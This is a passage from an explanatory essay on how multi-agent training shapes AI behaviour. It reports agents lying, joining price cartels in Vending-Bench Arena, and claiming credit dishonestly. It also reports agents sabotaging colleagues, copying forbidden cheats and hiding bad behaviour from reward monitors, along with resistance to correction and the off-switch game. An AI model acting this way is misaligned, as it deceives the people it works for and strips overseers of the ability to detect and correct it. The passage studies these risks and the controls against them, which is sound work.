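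*Relative-performance training* gives several agents a shared task but rewards each according to how much it seems to have contributed. This should discourage the laziness that shared rewards can produce. But agents may learn to claim credit dishonestly, or to hide their work so that others cannot take credit for it.

*Competitive training* may encourage agents to exploit rivals and seek power over them. Anderson links Claude's lies and price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena partly to training meant to help it resist hostile agents. Anderson says this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs still saw Opus 4.8 join some cartels. Learning to resist other agents might also make a model hold more firmly to its current goal, making it harder for people to correct.

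The agents that attacked Hugging Face were too ready to follow a group, while those in Anthropic's software experiment stuck too rigidly to their separate instructions. Training that corrects one of these faults could worsen the other. Adding a monitor to the reward may not solve this, because agents that still gain from bad behaviour have an incentive to hide it.

Much of this is prediction. Developers are publicly known to train models to work as subagents, but there is little public information about other kinds of multi-agent training. Only a few cases link a particular kind of training to a particular failure, and in those cases much besides the training also differed.

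### Were the agents really safe alone?

A sceptic could reply that an agent which sabotages colleagues or copies a forbidden cheat was never safe, and that testing it alone failed to reveal the problem. On this view, better training of individual agents would prevent many of these failures. Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to copy any cheat supports this, as do Mythos 5's truces. Newer models are also better at combining their work. When Anthropic asked large groups of agents to write a game, the older models left many contributions unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by avoiding shared files, while Sonnet 5 managed to share code as well.

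The reply works less well for the negotiators in chicken or the agents in the off-switch game. Each agent would pass any test that examined it alone, and the failure depends on how their choices combine. But these are mathematical models, and they do not show how often such situations will arise in practice. Testing agents together would help answer that. Anderson found only two such tests in the reports developers publish with new models: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic evaluations of Claude Opus 5.

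Large teams can also work within strict limits. In the experiment Martin describes, 1,000 agents reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, each in an isolated environment without internet access. One program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. But these agents all had the same goal, and a computer could check whether each proof was correct. Agents with different owners may not share a goal or produce work that a computer can check.

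Most of the experiments placed copies of one model in artificial settings, which may exaggerate some dangers and hide others. Anthropic expects real-world agents to behave less alike, because they will have different backgrounds and often run on different models. This should make simultaneous failures less common, but it could also cause more misunderstandings, like those that left mixed groups of models just short of a shared target.
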